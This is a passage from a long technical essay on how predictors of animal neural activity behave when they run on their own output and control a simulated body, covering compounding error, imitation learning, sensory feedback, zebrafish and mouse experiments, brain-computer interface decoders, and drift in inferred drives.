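The third row undermines the apparently strong evidence against recursion in the first two. When Duan and colleagues made POCO's population encoder produce the forecast by itself, it did about as badly as the transformer, although it predicted all 16 steps directly. The recurrent network in the last row was recursive and still beat the repeated value on every dataset. The design of the network evidently matters a great deal, so these scores don't show how much recursion itself worsens a forecast. Duan and colleagues also tested the models on activity from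 a simulated chaotic network, where the recursive transformer and the recurrent network both beat POCO. They suggest that real recordings are harder because their statistics change over time and their noise differs from neuron to neuron.

A comparison on mouse cortex suggests that compounding errors account for only part of the decline. In *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used widefield imaging, which films the glow of the cortex from above, to record spontaneous activity at 35 images a second. They averaged the signal over each of four regions in five recordings. They tested a classical autoregression, which computes each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones and feeds its predictions back in as inputs, and PatchTST, which predicts all future steps at once. Both got steadily worse until they were hardly better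 than predicting the past average at every step. The autoregression's error passed 95 percent of that simple forecast's error after 1.28 seconds, and PatchTST's after 1.80.

The half-second gap is at best a rough measure of how much recursion degrades the forecast, because PatchTST is also a more flexible model. But even the direct forecast, which never uses its own output, became nearly useless within two seconds. Lu and colleagues leave open whether this limit comes from the models or from the brain.

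Their autoregression also shows that a long forecast can fail without exploding. Its predictions faded towards the average, as they must in any such model of a signal with stable statistics. This happens when L is below 1 and no new information arrives. If an engineer fed these predictions to a readout, the commands to the body would probably stop changing within a couple of seconds.

### Following the recording or behaving like it

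Even a perfect model of a fish's brain could not follow a recording for long if the brain were chaotic. Its one-step error would be zero, but researchers would have to set its starting state from an imperfect measurement. If the starting error were 0.01 and grew by a factor of L = 1.05 each step, then after about 95 steps, or just under 5 seconds, the model's activity would differ from the fish's by as much as the fish's activity normally fluctuates. Even without chaos, if neurons fire partly at random, the same brain restarted from the same state would produce a different run each time, so a perfect model's run would also differ from the recording.

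For long runs, it makes more sense to compare the model's statistics with those of the recording. The model fish need not swim at the same moments as the recorded fish, but it should swim about as often, in bouts of similar length, and its neurons should show the same rhythms and correlations. Similarly, a climate model can predict the right number of storms per winter without predicting their dates. Comparing statistics also suits a closed loop better, because when the body is in a new environment there is no recording to match.

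Researchers in dynamical systems reconstruction, among them Daniel Durstewitz's group, build models for this purpose. Many systems settle into a limited set of states that they keep revisiting, called an attractor. A steady rhythm is a simple attractor, and a chaotic system has a more intricate one. *Position* (2026), which argues for using this approach in forecasting generally, describes the usual tests. Researchers let the model run freely for a long time and compare the distribution of states it visits with the real system's. They also compare Lyapunov exponents and the strength of each rhythm, given by the power spectrum. *Two-shot learning of multiple strange attractors* (2026) uses one score for how long a forecast stays accurate and another for the long-run properties of the attractor.

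To get these properties right, a model has to be trained while running on its own output, but long free runs are hard to train on. Training calculates how a small change in each of the model's connections would affect its later errors. In a chaotic model that effect grows roughly as Lⁿ, as errors do, so with L at 1.05 it grows more than a hundredfold in 100 steps. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz showed in 2022 that these training signals always diverge in recurrent networks with chaotic dynamics. They proposed sparse teacher forcing, in which the model runs freely but has its state reset to the true one every several steps. The right interval depends on how fast the system's errors grow, because the model learns nothing about its own drift if the resets are too frequent, and the training signals become useless if they are too rare.

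The recurrent network in the POCO comparison is the type Durstewitz's group uses, and Duan and colleagues trained it with a reset every four steps. Its scores on real recordings were mediocre, but they measured how closely it followed the recording, which is not the method's main purpose. *Learning Generalizable Reconstruction of High-Dimensional Neural Dynamics* (2026), on electrical recordings from the hippocampus, says that such models remain sensitive to the number of hidden variables and the details of teacher forcing when researchers extend them to long recordings. The approach has the right aim for a predictor that must run for minutes, but there is still little evidence that it works on large brain recordings.

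Matching statistics has limits too. Most of the measures in *Position* strictly make sense only for an endless run of a system whose statistics stay the same, but Minnick and colleagues found that firing statistics shifted within a two-hour session. A model can also match the statistics perfectly while ignoring sensory input. A body driven by an endlessly repeated recording would swim as often as the original fish did, in bouts of the same length, but it would not avoid walls. A predictor that controls a body also needs to respond correctly to each situation, including those its own mistakes create.

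### When errors change what the model senses

Engineers met this problem earlier in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from records of what the expert perceived and did. For example, a program can learn to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of steering back from the verge. When the program makes a small mistake and drifts, it receives views unlike those in its training data. It then makes larger mistakes, which lead to even less familiar views. This difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is called covariate shift.

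Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on how many steps a learner gets wrong when it imitates an expert. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations the expert would meet. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at step t spoils all the remaining steps of a run of length T. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most about εT²/2, which grows with the square of the run's length. If the learner always recovered at once, the expected number would be εT, which grows in proportion to the length.

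With ε at 0.001, a learner that never recovers loses an average of about 5 steps in a run of 100 and about 19 in a run of 200. A learner that recovers at once loses 0.1 steps in the shorter run and 0.2 in the longer one. Quadratic growth in the loss is a worst case, and many real systems do better. Ross and Bagnell also proposed training the learner on situations that arise from its own actions, which requires access to the expert during training.

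For a neural-activity predictor, the expert is the living brain, and a situation is a stretch of neural activity and what the animal senses during it. The inner loop alone can produce unfamiliar neural histories. The outer loop adds unfamiliar sights and touches, such as a wall that the recorded fish never swam close to. Because the predictor has no task, "cost" here means a departure from what the animal would have done.

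The quadratic bound takes the one-step error as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead asked how much expert data a learner needs. They analysed training with a logarithmic penalty, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the learner assigned to the expert's actual action. These logarithms add up over a recording to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so training on single steps also fits the learner to whole runs. Longer recordings also supply more evidence about each step. Under their assumptions, the amount of data needed does not grow with the length of the run if the total reward at stake stays fixed. If every step carries its own reward, the lost reward grows linearly with the length of the run instead of quadratically.

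The key assumption is that the learner could represent the expert's behaviour exactly. A second assumption limits how complex the set of possible behaviours may be, and the linear result applies to an expert that follows one fixed, deterministic rule throughout the run. The Poisson penalty in the mouse-spike study is a logarithmic penalty, so the first part of the argument applies there too. But the key assumption almost certainly fails, because a mouse's next spikes depend on the screen, on unrecorded neurons and on events more than half a second old, and no setting of the model's parameters can supply that missing information.

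Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found a much more pessimistic result for actions that can take any value in a range, such as forces and steering angles. In the problems they construct, the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away exponentially, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Even so, any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from the expert's data can make larger errors when it acts than it does on that data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

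An imitator can make a stable body unstable even if it fits the recordings perfectly, as a much simpler example than theirs shows. Let x be a body's deviation from its usual posture, and suppose x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), where u is the command. Without commands, deviations shrink by a tenth at each step. If the expert almost never deviates, the recordings show only that u is 0 when x is 0. An imitator that has learned u = 0.2x fits those recordings perfectly. But once something disturbs the body, x is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 at each step, so the deviation grows.

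Simchowitz and colleagues list several ways to avoid this problem. The expert's data may be spread out enough to show how the expert responds to deviations. The imitator may also be more complex, for example by using its past as well as its present state, changing its response abruptly, or acting with a degree of randomness that depends strongly on the situation. They use this to explain why robots often do better when they commit to a short sequence of actions at a time or draw their actions from a learned distribution.

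Neither result was developed for brain predictors, and which one fits better depends partly on how an engineer runs the predictor. Spike counts are discrete and random, like the actions in many problems that Foster and colleagues' theory covers. If the engineer feeds predicted averages into a smooth readout, the system is more like the smooth, deterministic imitator in the pessimistic result. Drawing random spikes and using a longer history may help, though neither guarantees stability. Recordings of animals repeatedly pushed off course would probably help more, because they would include the brain's corrections.

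### How feedback through the body can reduce errors

The outer loop can also make a predictor more reliable than it is in a free run. Suppose that a body left alone drifts off course according to x(t+1) = 1.05x(t), and that errors in the predicted activity add up to 0.01 at each step. After 100 steps the deviation can reach about 26, as before. Now let the model sense the deviation and issue a correction, so that

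x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −0.2x(t)

The factor falls to 1.05 − 0.2 = 0.85, so the deviation can never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.85), or about 0.067, however long the system runs. The predictor is no more accurate than before, but its input now reflects the effects of its earlier errors, and its response cancels most of those effects.

A larval zebrafish has a loop of this kind. It swims along with moving stripes, a response that in nature helps it hold its place in a current. If a predictor made the fish swim slightly too weakly, the stripes would drift past its eyes. If the predictor had learned how the fish responds to drifting stripes, it would then make the fish swim more strongly.

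This feedback pulls the system towards whatever the loop regulates, here x = 0, and not back to the recording. If the recorded fish had drifted to x = 0.5 at some moment, a well-regulated model would be at about 0 and might differ from the recording more than a badly regulated one. The feedback also doesn't correct every error. Two patterns of neural activity that lead to the same swimming produce the same view of the stripes, so the feedback is the same for both. Errors in slow internal states may go uncorrected for a long time if they have little effect on what the fish sees from moment to moment.

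The benefit also depends on speed. In the example above, errors still die away when the correction responds to a deviation from up to six steps earlier. With a delay of seven steps, or 350 milliseconds, each correction arrives so late that it pushes the body past its target, and the swings get larger. A system that took measurements only once a second, like a predictor built on slow calcium imaging, and held its correction constant in between would do worse still. Each second, the body's error would grow about fourfold and switch sides. A smaller correction, chosen to suit the slower timing, could avoid the overshoot in this simple case.

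Feedback with the wrong sign makes the deviation grow faster from the first step. If the correction is +0.2x, the factor becomes 1.25, and the deviation can reach 1 after 15 steps instead of 37 without feedback. This can happen because an engineer chose the wrong sign for the readout or because the predictor learned the wrong response to a rare sensation. A one-step test on recordings would probably miss the second fault, because rare sensations contribute little to an average score.

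An experiment with simulated soft bodies shows how uncertain the outcome can be, though it involved no neural recordings. In *Backpropagation through Soft Body*, Tomioka, Inoue and colleagues (2025) built caterpillar-like robots from 10 point masses and 24 springs. At first, a generator sent each spring a fixed wave signal, regardless of what the body was doing. They tuned the waves and springs together until the robots moved forward. They then fitted a simple feedback layer to reproduce the wave signals from the springs' current lengths, adding noise during the fitting to make the layer more robust. Finally, they removed the generator and let the feedback layer drive the body.

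Of 20 robots that had learned to move forward, 8 kept at least 70 percent of their speed after the switch from the generator to the feedback layer. The feedback layer had much the same problem as a predictor trained with teacher forcing. It had learned from body movements that the correct signal produced, but after the switch it had to work from movements that its own output produced. Tomioka and colleagues suggest that a gradual transition might raise the success rate.

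They also pushed the masses out of place to see whether the closed-loop systems would recover. Some robots gradually regained their speed, while others slowed suddenly and stopped. On average, the closed-loop systems recovered about as often as those with the wave generator, so closing the loop did not by itself make them more fragile. In a second task, a soft body traced a looping curve, and some systems failed to return to the curve and settled into a different stable motion that they had not been trained to produce. A body driven by a neural-activity predictor might also settle into a stable motion that the recorded animals never made, and an observer could easily mistake it for a preference.

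## Does a real brain behave differently when its actions stop having effects?

An animal's brain changes with its circumstances, including whether the animal's actions have any effect, so it is not a fixed standard for judging a predictor. To keep the brain still under a microscope, researchers often fix the animal's head in place or paralyse the animal. They show it images chosen in advance, or images that a computer moves in response to the animal's efforts. A predictor learns how the brain behaves in that situation, so an engineer who gives the predictor a freely moving body is running it under different conditions from those it learned.

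### Fish that stop trying

In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019) held larval zebrafish in place in a virtual swimming arena. Stripes drifting forward under each fish made it try to swim along with them. In the closed-loop condition, a computer detected each attempt and moved the stripes as if the fish had advanced. In the open-loop condition, the stripes kept drifting at the same speed whatever the fish did. After tens of seconds of failed attempts, the fish stopped swimming and stayed passive for about as long.

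Whole-brain recordings pointed to a pathway that begins with a group of hindbrain neurons that responded specifically to failed attempts. These neurons release noradrenaline, a chemical linked to arousal, and they activated radial astrocytes, a type of glia (brain cells that are not neurons). Calcium built up in the astrocytes as failures accumulated, and the astrocytes then activated inhibitory neurons that suppress swimming.

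Mu and colleagues interfered with the pathway to test whether it caused the passivity. Destroying cells in the pathway made fish give up less readily, and artificially activating either the noradrenaline neurons or the astrocytes could stop a fish swimming. The astrocytes therefore help cause the passivity.

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, found that the fish first swim harder, often with violent struggling movements, and only then stop. The same noradrenaline neurons drive both phases through different receptors. A drug that blocks one type of receptor prevented the calcium rise in the astrocytes and reduced the passivity, but left the burst of effort intact. Blocking another type weakened the burst.

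Chen and colleagues also worked out how the astrocytes signal to the neurons that stop the swimming. The astrocytes release ATP, which enzymes outside the cells convert to adenosine, and the adenosine excites those neurons. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, made the fish less passive without reducing their struggles. When they silenced the neurons with a drug and activated the astrocytes directly, ATP still rose, so its release does not need neurons to fire.

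Something similar may happen in mammals. *Calcium dynamics in habenular astrocytes regulate active coping within behavioral transitions* (2025) reports that mice kept up vigorous efforts for longer when researchers disrupted calcium signalling in astrocytes of the lateral habenula, a region connected to the brain's aversion circuits.

A zebrafish's readiness to swim thus depends on whether swimming has an effect. The stripes can drift at the same speed in both conditions, and the fish has the same brain and the same tendency to hold its place, so only the effect of its actions differs. Recordings show a motivated fish when the loop works and a fish that struggles and then gives up when the loop is broken.

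A predictor trained only on the working loop has no examples of an animal giving up when its actions stop having effects, so it may keep issuing swimming commands indefinitely if its body gets stuck. If a predictor is trained only on imposed stimuli, many of its examples may come from passive animals, and it could fail to move a body that works normally.

An accurate predictor could also look broken. Suppose an engineer's readout misses the swimming commands, so the simulated stripes never respond. A real fish in that position would stop trying to swim after a while, and an accurate model of it should too. The engineer would see the simulated fish swim briefly and then stop, and might well blame the forecasts when the fault is in the readout.

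Existing predictors would have difficulty becoming passive at the right time. The count of failures builds up over tens of seconds, partly as calcium in glia, but the zebrafish model of Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues uses only about four seconds of neural activity and stimulus. The swim-suppressing neurons stay active during passivity, so a model could learn to continue a passive spell from neural activity alone, but predicting when the spell starts is harder. Mu and colleagues recorded both astrocytes and neurons, so a predictor could use both recordings, though it would also need a longer memory. Keller and colleagues trained a virtual zebrafish that became passive, but they used a built-in incentive rather than recordings.

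### How feedback quiets neural activity

Even when an animal keeps trying, losing control of its sensory input can change its neural activity. Buckley and Toyoizumi (2018), in *A theory of how active behavior stabilises neural activity*, start from a simple equation in which B is the shared activity of a group of neurons:

dB/dt = −B/τ + wB + I + noise

The first term makes activity decay over a time τ. The second is the feedback, with strength w, that the activity causes through the body and the world. I is external input that the animal did not cause. In an open loop, w is zero. When the feedback is negative, as when a fish swims along with the stripes, the variance of the activity and its response to a steady input are both smaller than in an open loop by a factor of 1 − wτ.

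Buckley and Toyoizumi add a third condition, replay. The experimenters record the sensory input from a closed-loop run and later play it back to the same brain. The input is identical, but it no longer responds to what the brain is doing. The random part of the brain's activity is different the second time, so input that cancelled fluctuations in the first run becomes an additional disturbance in the second. If the feedback is as strong as the leak (wτ = −1), the formulas give the following variances, relative to the open loop:

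| Condition | Variance of neural activity |
|---|---|
| Open loop, no feedback | 1 |
| Closed loop | 0.5 |
| Replay of the closed-loop input | about 1.17 |

Researchers put a model in the replay condition when they let it run on its own output but give it the sensory input that the animal's movements produced. In this example, even a perfect model would then fluctuate with more than twice the variance of the recording, so it would fail a comparison of statistics that it should pass.

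To check the theory, Buckley and Toyoizumi reanalysed recordings of 1,908 cells in 32 paralysed zebrafish larvae. Signals from the motor nerves controlled the speed of the stripes for three minutes, and then the fish saw a replay of the same stripes for another three. As predicted, slow fluctuations were smaller on average in the closed loop than during the replay, and the cells' activity was less correlated.

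They also estimated how strongly each cell's activity fed back on itself through the swimming and the stripes. On average, this feedback was negative and peaked after about one second. The closed loop tended to quiet cells more if their estimated feedback was stronger, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The cells that best fitted the theory clustered in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement.

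The data support the theory, but not very strongly. The overall drop in fluctuations only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and a correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the variation between cells unexplained. The replay always came second, so tiredness or habituation could have contributed to the drop. The analysis also assumes that the brain's circuits respond to the stripes the same way in both conditions. Mu and colleagues' later work makes that assumption doubtful, because a replay also makes swimming futile. The fish did swim less during the replay, although Buckley and Toyoizumi found that motor activity did not account for the change in fluctuations.

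When a rat or mouse starts sweeping its whiskers, slow fluctuations in the part of the cortex that processes touch become smaller. Buckley and Toyoizumi reproduced this with a model in which feedback from the whiskers damps the fluctuations. But the fluctuations also shrink in animals whose whisker nerve has been cut, so feedback can't be the only cause. In their reanalysis of that experiment, the change took longer to appear in these animals, which suggests that feedback contributes.

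### When the expected image does not arrive

The fish gave up only after many seconds of failure, but other signals of a broken loop appear within a fraction of a second. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues had mice run through a virtual corridor whose walls moved at a speed set by the running. When the walls froze while a mouse was still running, many neurons in its visual cortex responded strongly. The same freeze, played back to a stationary mouse, produced a smaller response. Jordan and Keller (2020), in *Opposing Influence of Top-down and Bottom-up Input on Excitatory Layer 2/3 Neurons*, recorded from inside single cells and found that signals related to running and signals from the moving image have opposite effects on them, so when the image stops, nothing offsets the running signal.

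Many neuroscientists interpret this response, called visuomotor mismatch, as a prediction error, the difference between what the animal saw and what its movement should have made it see. *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex* offers a simpler explanation. In that study, mice watched drifting stripes that were never linked to their running. Neurons still responded strongly when the stripes stopped, and more so while the mouse ran. The neurons that responded to the stop tended to be those that respond most to slow-moving images. On this account, a visual response to the stop, boosted by running, is enough to explain the signal without any neuron comparing an expected image with a real one.

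Evidence from development favours the first reading. According to Widmer and colleagues (2022), mice raised without a link between their movement and what they see have no mismatch responses, and acquire them only after experiencing a normal link. An experiment on people also makes it less likely that movement simply amplifies every visual signal. In *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* (Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller, 2026), volunteers wearing headsets walked around a virtual corridor while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Every 10 to 15 seconds the view froze for half a second. The response to the freeze peaked after 180 milliseconds and was much larger than when seated volunteers watched a replay of the same freezes. But when the image jumped to the walker's true position and began moving again, the response was about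 the same size in both conditions. Simple amplification should have made that response larger during walking too.

A loop that has been unreliable for some time has different effects from a brief mismatch. In *Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex*, Yogesh and Keller (2025) measured the activity of nerve fibres that release serotonin in the cortex of four mice. The fibres did not respond to brief freezes. In visual cortex, however, they were more active during sessions in which the corridor's movement did not depend on the mouse's running than during sessions in which it did. Yogesh and Keller compared only moments when the mouse and the walls were still, so neither running nor the image can explain the difference. It seems to reflect the mouse's recent experience of control.

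The result needs repeating, because it comes from only four mice and there was no significant effect in a second brain area. If it holds up, the brain can be in different states at two moments with the same image and posture, and a predictor with half a second of history might have little information to distinguish them. A simulated body would add other mismatches, because every delay and every error in its physics makes the sensory consequences of a movement differ from those the animal learned to expect. A living brain would react to these differences, perhaps continuously, but the training data from a well-matched setup contain few such reactions for a predictor to learn from.

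### Why a working loop hides its own structure

Even if the brain never changes its state, the animal's activity in a closed loop determines what it senses, so activity and sensory input are correlated. A model fitted to a closed-loop recording may therefore fail to separate their effects on the activity that follows.

Buckley and Toyoizumi encountered this in the zebrafish data. They estimated each cell's response to the stripes twice, once from the replay and once from the closed loop. The two estimates generally differed, and differed most in cells that the feedback strongly quieted. Using the replay data to calculate how the loop would change the closed-loop estimate reduced the typical squared error by about a fifth.

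The simplest case needs only one neural variable. Let x be the activity of a swimming circuit, measured from its usual level, and u the visual input that it causes:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t), with u(t) = −k x(t)

Here a is the circuit's own tendency to sustain its activity, b is its sensitivity to vision, and k is how strongly the body and the world oppose the activity. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

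x(t+1) = (a − bk) x(t)

The recording determines only the combination a − bk, which is 0.85 with the numbers from the earlier example of a drifting body (a = 1.05, b = 1 and k = 0.2). A model with a = 0.85 and b = 0 fits the recording equally well, although it does not respond to vision. So does any other model on the line a = 0.85 + 0.2b. Neither more data of the same kind nor random noise added to the activity would help distinguish these models, because u would still follow x exactly.

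The models differ once the feedback changes. The table gives the factor by which activity is multiplied at each step.

| Feedback | Real circuit (a = 1.05, b = 1) | Model A (a = 0.95, b = 0.5) | Model B (a = 0.85, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded (k = 0.2) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cut off (k = 0) | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Twice as strong (k = 0.4) | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Reversed (k = −0.2) | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.85 |

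With the feedback cut off, the real circuit's activity grows by 5 percent a step. If it starts at 1, it reaches about 2.7 after 20 steps, while Model B's activity decays to 0.04. Model B's version of the circuit includes stability that actually came from the outside world. An engineer who tested Model B with a badly connected body would be reassured to see its activity settle, but would learn nothing about what the fish would do.

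Real feedback takes time. If u depends on the activity one step earlier, u(t) and x(t) are no longer copies of each other, and a model that uses only the latest activity and input can separate a from b. But most predictors use a longer history, and a model with access to x(t − 1) can infer the delayed visual input from the neural record and treat its effect as the brain's own dynamics. The mouse-spike model of Minnick and colleagues could easily do this, since it receives no visual input and uses ten bins of history.

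The remedy is to change the input in a way that the brain did not cause. Suppose that the experimenters add a small random push p(t) to the motion of the stripes, so that u(t) = −k x(t) + p(t). Then

x(t+1) = (a − bk) x(t) + b p(t)

The push is unrelated to the activity, so the change that follows it gives b. The experimenters know k because they programmed the link between swimming and stripes, so they can then calculate a. A push of 0.1 delivered when x is zero would raise the real circuit's next activity to 0.1, while Model B would predict no change. There have to be enough pushes, and they have to be large enough to stand out from the noise.

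Varying k also works. The recorded factor is 0.85 at k = 0.2 and would be 0.65 at k = 0.4, and only a = 1.05 with b = 1 fits both. Yogesh and Keller varied the link this way for a different purpose, in blocks of 30 or 60 seconds, and found more serotonin-fibre activity after blocks in which running moved the walls faster. The brain's own a and b might therefore change with k, but the calculation assumes they stay the same. A full replay also breaks the link between x and u, but it can make an animal passive. Short, unpredictable pushes in an otherwise working loop seem safest because they leave the animal in control.

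Park and colleagues are optimistic about learning from closed-loop behaviour. They cite work showing that researchers can infer both a system's dynamics and its control objectives from partial observations. The example above doesn't rule this out, but it means that researchers need something beyond a passive recording of one fixed loop, such as varied conditions or an assumption about the animal's goal.

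### Decoders that do well offline and worse online

Brain-computer interfaces provide direct evidence about what happens when a model fitted to recordings starts controlling something. A decoder translates a person's or monkey's neural activity into the movement of a cursor or robotic hand. In an offline test, researchers run the decoder on stored recordings and compare its output with the movements the subject made or was asked to attempt. In an online test, the subject sees the cursor move and can correct it.

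Offline and closed-loop tests can favour different decoder designs. Cunningham, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2011) studied how long a decoder should count spikes for each reading. Offline, counts over 100 to 300 milliseconds worked best, because longer counts average out more noise. But when people controlled a cursor through simulated neural activity, counts over 25 to 50 milliseconds gave better control, and a test with a monkey confirmed this. Shorter counts are noisier, but they make the cursor respond sooner, so the user can correct an error before it grows.

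Networks with memory can also fail online because they learn the rhythm of their training data. In *Brain control of bimanual movement enabled by recurrent neural networks* (2024), Deo, Willett and colleagues trained recurrent networks to let a person with paralysis control two cursors at once. The training data came from movements attempted on cue, which have a regular rhythm. A recurrent network can learn that rhythm as well as how neural activity relates to movement, and so score well offline by anticipating when a movement should start and stop. Online, the user chooses when to move and makes small corrections at irregular times. Deo and colleagues stretched and compressed pieces of the training data in time and changed their order, so the network could no longer rely on the rhythm. This helped the decoders work online, and the participant could move both cursors simultaneously.

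Memorised patterns can also make online control look better than it is. In *Balancing Memorization and Generalization in RNNs for High Performance Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Costello, Temmar and colleagues, 2023), monkeys controlled virtual fingers. Throughput, which combines speed and accuracy, was on average 18 percent higher with recurrent decoders than with a convolutional network. When the task involved only a few movements, the recurrent decoders could memorise them and matched the monkeys' control with their own hands, but the decoders' performance fell as the number of movements grew.

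A neural-activity predictor can learn the same shortcut whenever its recordings come from an experiment with a fixed schedule. If a stimulus arrives every few seconds, the model can forecast the brain's response from the time since the last stimulus. In a simulated world without that schedule, the model might still produce the response at the old intervals, and the readout would turn it into a movement with no visible cause.

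When a predictor controls the body, it is at a disadvantage because there is no living brain in the loop to compensate for its errors. Steven Chase, Andrew Schwartz and Robert Kass showed in 2009 that a decoder that clearly outperforms another offline can lose much of its advantage online, because subjects learn to compensate for certain errors in the weaker decoder. For example, if a decoder always steers too far to the left, a monkey can aim further to the right. The predictor can compensate only in ways that it learned from the recordings.

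## How can an apparent drive shift when the model reads its own output?

A neural-activity predictor has no separate record of an aim or a drive, unlike a monkey, which can correct a faulty cursor because it still has its own aim. If hunger affects the next forecast, the model has to estimate hunger from recent neural activity and sensory input. Once the inner loop closes, that neural activity is the model's own output, so each random draw becomes evidence for the next estimate. The apparent drive can therefore change even when every one-step forecast is as good as the available information allows, which makes this a separate problem from compounding error.

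### Actions that look like clues

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the mechanism with a guessing game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't show what the expert knew. The model forecasts the expert's results well, since it correctly predicts a prize as soon as the expert opens a box. When the model has to choose, it has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own pick as it would the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

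The expert's choice is a clue because the position of the prize caused it. The model's random pick had no such cause. Causal notation marks the difference with the operator do(), which means that something other than the usual causes set the action:

P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½

Hunger can take the place of the prize. Suppose that, in the recordings, a hungry animal approaches food with probability 0.8 at each opportunity and a sated one with probability 0.3, and that the model's starting history leaves the two states equally likely. The chance of an approach is then 0.55. If the model's random draw comes out as an approach, its next forecast will reflect

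P(hungry | approach) = (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

The chance of a second approach rises to 0.66. After five approaches in a row, the estimate of hunger is 0.99, and the body behaves almost exactly like a hungry animal's, although its energy store has not changed. A system that treated its approaches as interventions would keep the estimate at 0.5 until it got information from elsewhere, such as a signal from the gut.

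The apparent drive can shift even if the model has no internal variable for hunger. Training favours accurate forecasts, and a recorded animal that has approached five times is likely to approach a sixth.

Sensory feedback can correct a false estimate, but only if it outweighs the false evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated an imitator playing five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert it imitated picked the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. In three runs of twenty rounds, the imitator treated its own past choices as if they were the expert's, and in two of the three it settled on a wrong machine. In one of those two runs, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. In three further runs, it treated its choices as interventions, and each time it ended up playing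 mostly the best machine.

Losing did so little to change the imitator's choice because each pick of machine 3 counted as stronger evidence for that machine than the loss counted against it. The expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 when machine 3 is the best as when machine 1 is (0.6 against 0.1), while a loss on machine 3 is only a third as likely (0.25 against 0.75). The imitator multiplies the two ratios, so every losing round on machine 3 doubles the odds it gives to machine 3 being the best. In the hunger example, each sampled approach multiplies the odds of hunger by about 2.7. A feeling of fullness that is twice as common in sated animals as in hungry ones only halves those odds, so it would not cancel even one approach.

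Animals seem to have some protection against this kind of mistake. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to its sensory areas, which can then discount the sensations the movement causes. Ortega and colleagues mention that this may be why people can't tickle themselves. An ordinary neural-activity predictor has no equivalent, because nothing in its history distinguishes recorded activity from activity it produced.

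More recordings or a larger network would not remove the error, because it comes from a cause missing from the data. Ortega and colleagues show that the error vanishes when the model's observations reveal the hidden cause, and becomes small when they nearly reveal it. A predictor with a clear and steady signal of the body's energy level would therefore be much less likely to treat its own output as evidence of hunger.

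### Random settling and one-way drift

In a calibrated model, self-generated evidence doesn't favour hunger on average. The first draw is an approach with probability 0.55, which raises the estimate to 0.727, and a non-approach with probability 0.45, which lowers it to 0.222. The average is

0.55 × 0.727 + 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.5

The same holds at every later step, so the estimate is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. But in a single run, the estimate rarely stays near 0.5. A few chance approaches make more approaches likely, and the estimate eventually gets close to 1 or to 0. Over many runs, half settle on hungry and half on sated. Two identical bodies with identical predictors and starting histories could therefore behave for a long time as if one were starving and the other full.

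Statisticians deliberately use this behaviour. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) describes a procedure called predictive resampling, which draws the next data point from a forecasting rule, adds it to the data, and repeats until the quantity of interest settles. Separate runs settle on different values, and the spread of those values measures how uncertain the quantity is given the original data. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) explains that this spread matches the answer from ordinary Bayesian statistics if the order of the data points carries no information.

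Letting the drive settle at random is therefore correct for simulating typical animals. Half the recorded animals in the example were hungry, so half the simulated ones should be too. But when the predictor controls a particular body, the randomly chosen drive may not match that body's energy level.

When calibration fails, the runs can all shift in the same direction. The cause may be how an engineer turns the model's forecasts into outputs, rather than the trained model itself.

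| How the engineer produces each output | What happens to the estimate of hunger, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Random draw, using the model's probabilities | Settles near 1 in half the runs and near 0 in the other half |
| Always the more probable action | Reaches 0.99 after five steps in every run |
| Predicted average, fed back as a fraction | Falls below 0.1 after 14 steps in every run |

All three rows use the same trained model. In the second row, an approach is slightly more probable than not at the first step, so the engineer's rule always selects it, and each approach makes the next one more probable. The third row assumes that the model treats a value of 0.55 as 0.55 of an approach, which is evidence for hunger, and 0.45 of a non-approach, which is evidence against it. A non-approach lowers the odds of hunger more than an approach raises them, so the estimate falls, slowly at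 first and then faster.

Errors inside the model have a similar effect. If it sampled approaches 5 percentage points too often but interpreted them as before, the average estimate would rise from 0.5 to about 0.525 after one step, and more than half the runs would eventually settle on hunger.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether language models keep their average forecast constant when they read their own output. In one task, each model saw 50 tosses of a biased coin and then generated either 25 or 100 more. When generating 25, most models stayed within the range expected of a calibrated forecaster, though GPT-4 often did not. When generating 100, models left that range more often. On a task with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly left the range even in a fairly short continuation.

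Falck and colleagues call such shifts "introspective hallucinations" because a model changes its forecasts by querying itself, without new information. They mostly avoided very long continuations, where they had often seen the models go wrong.

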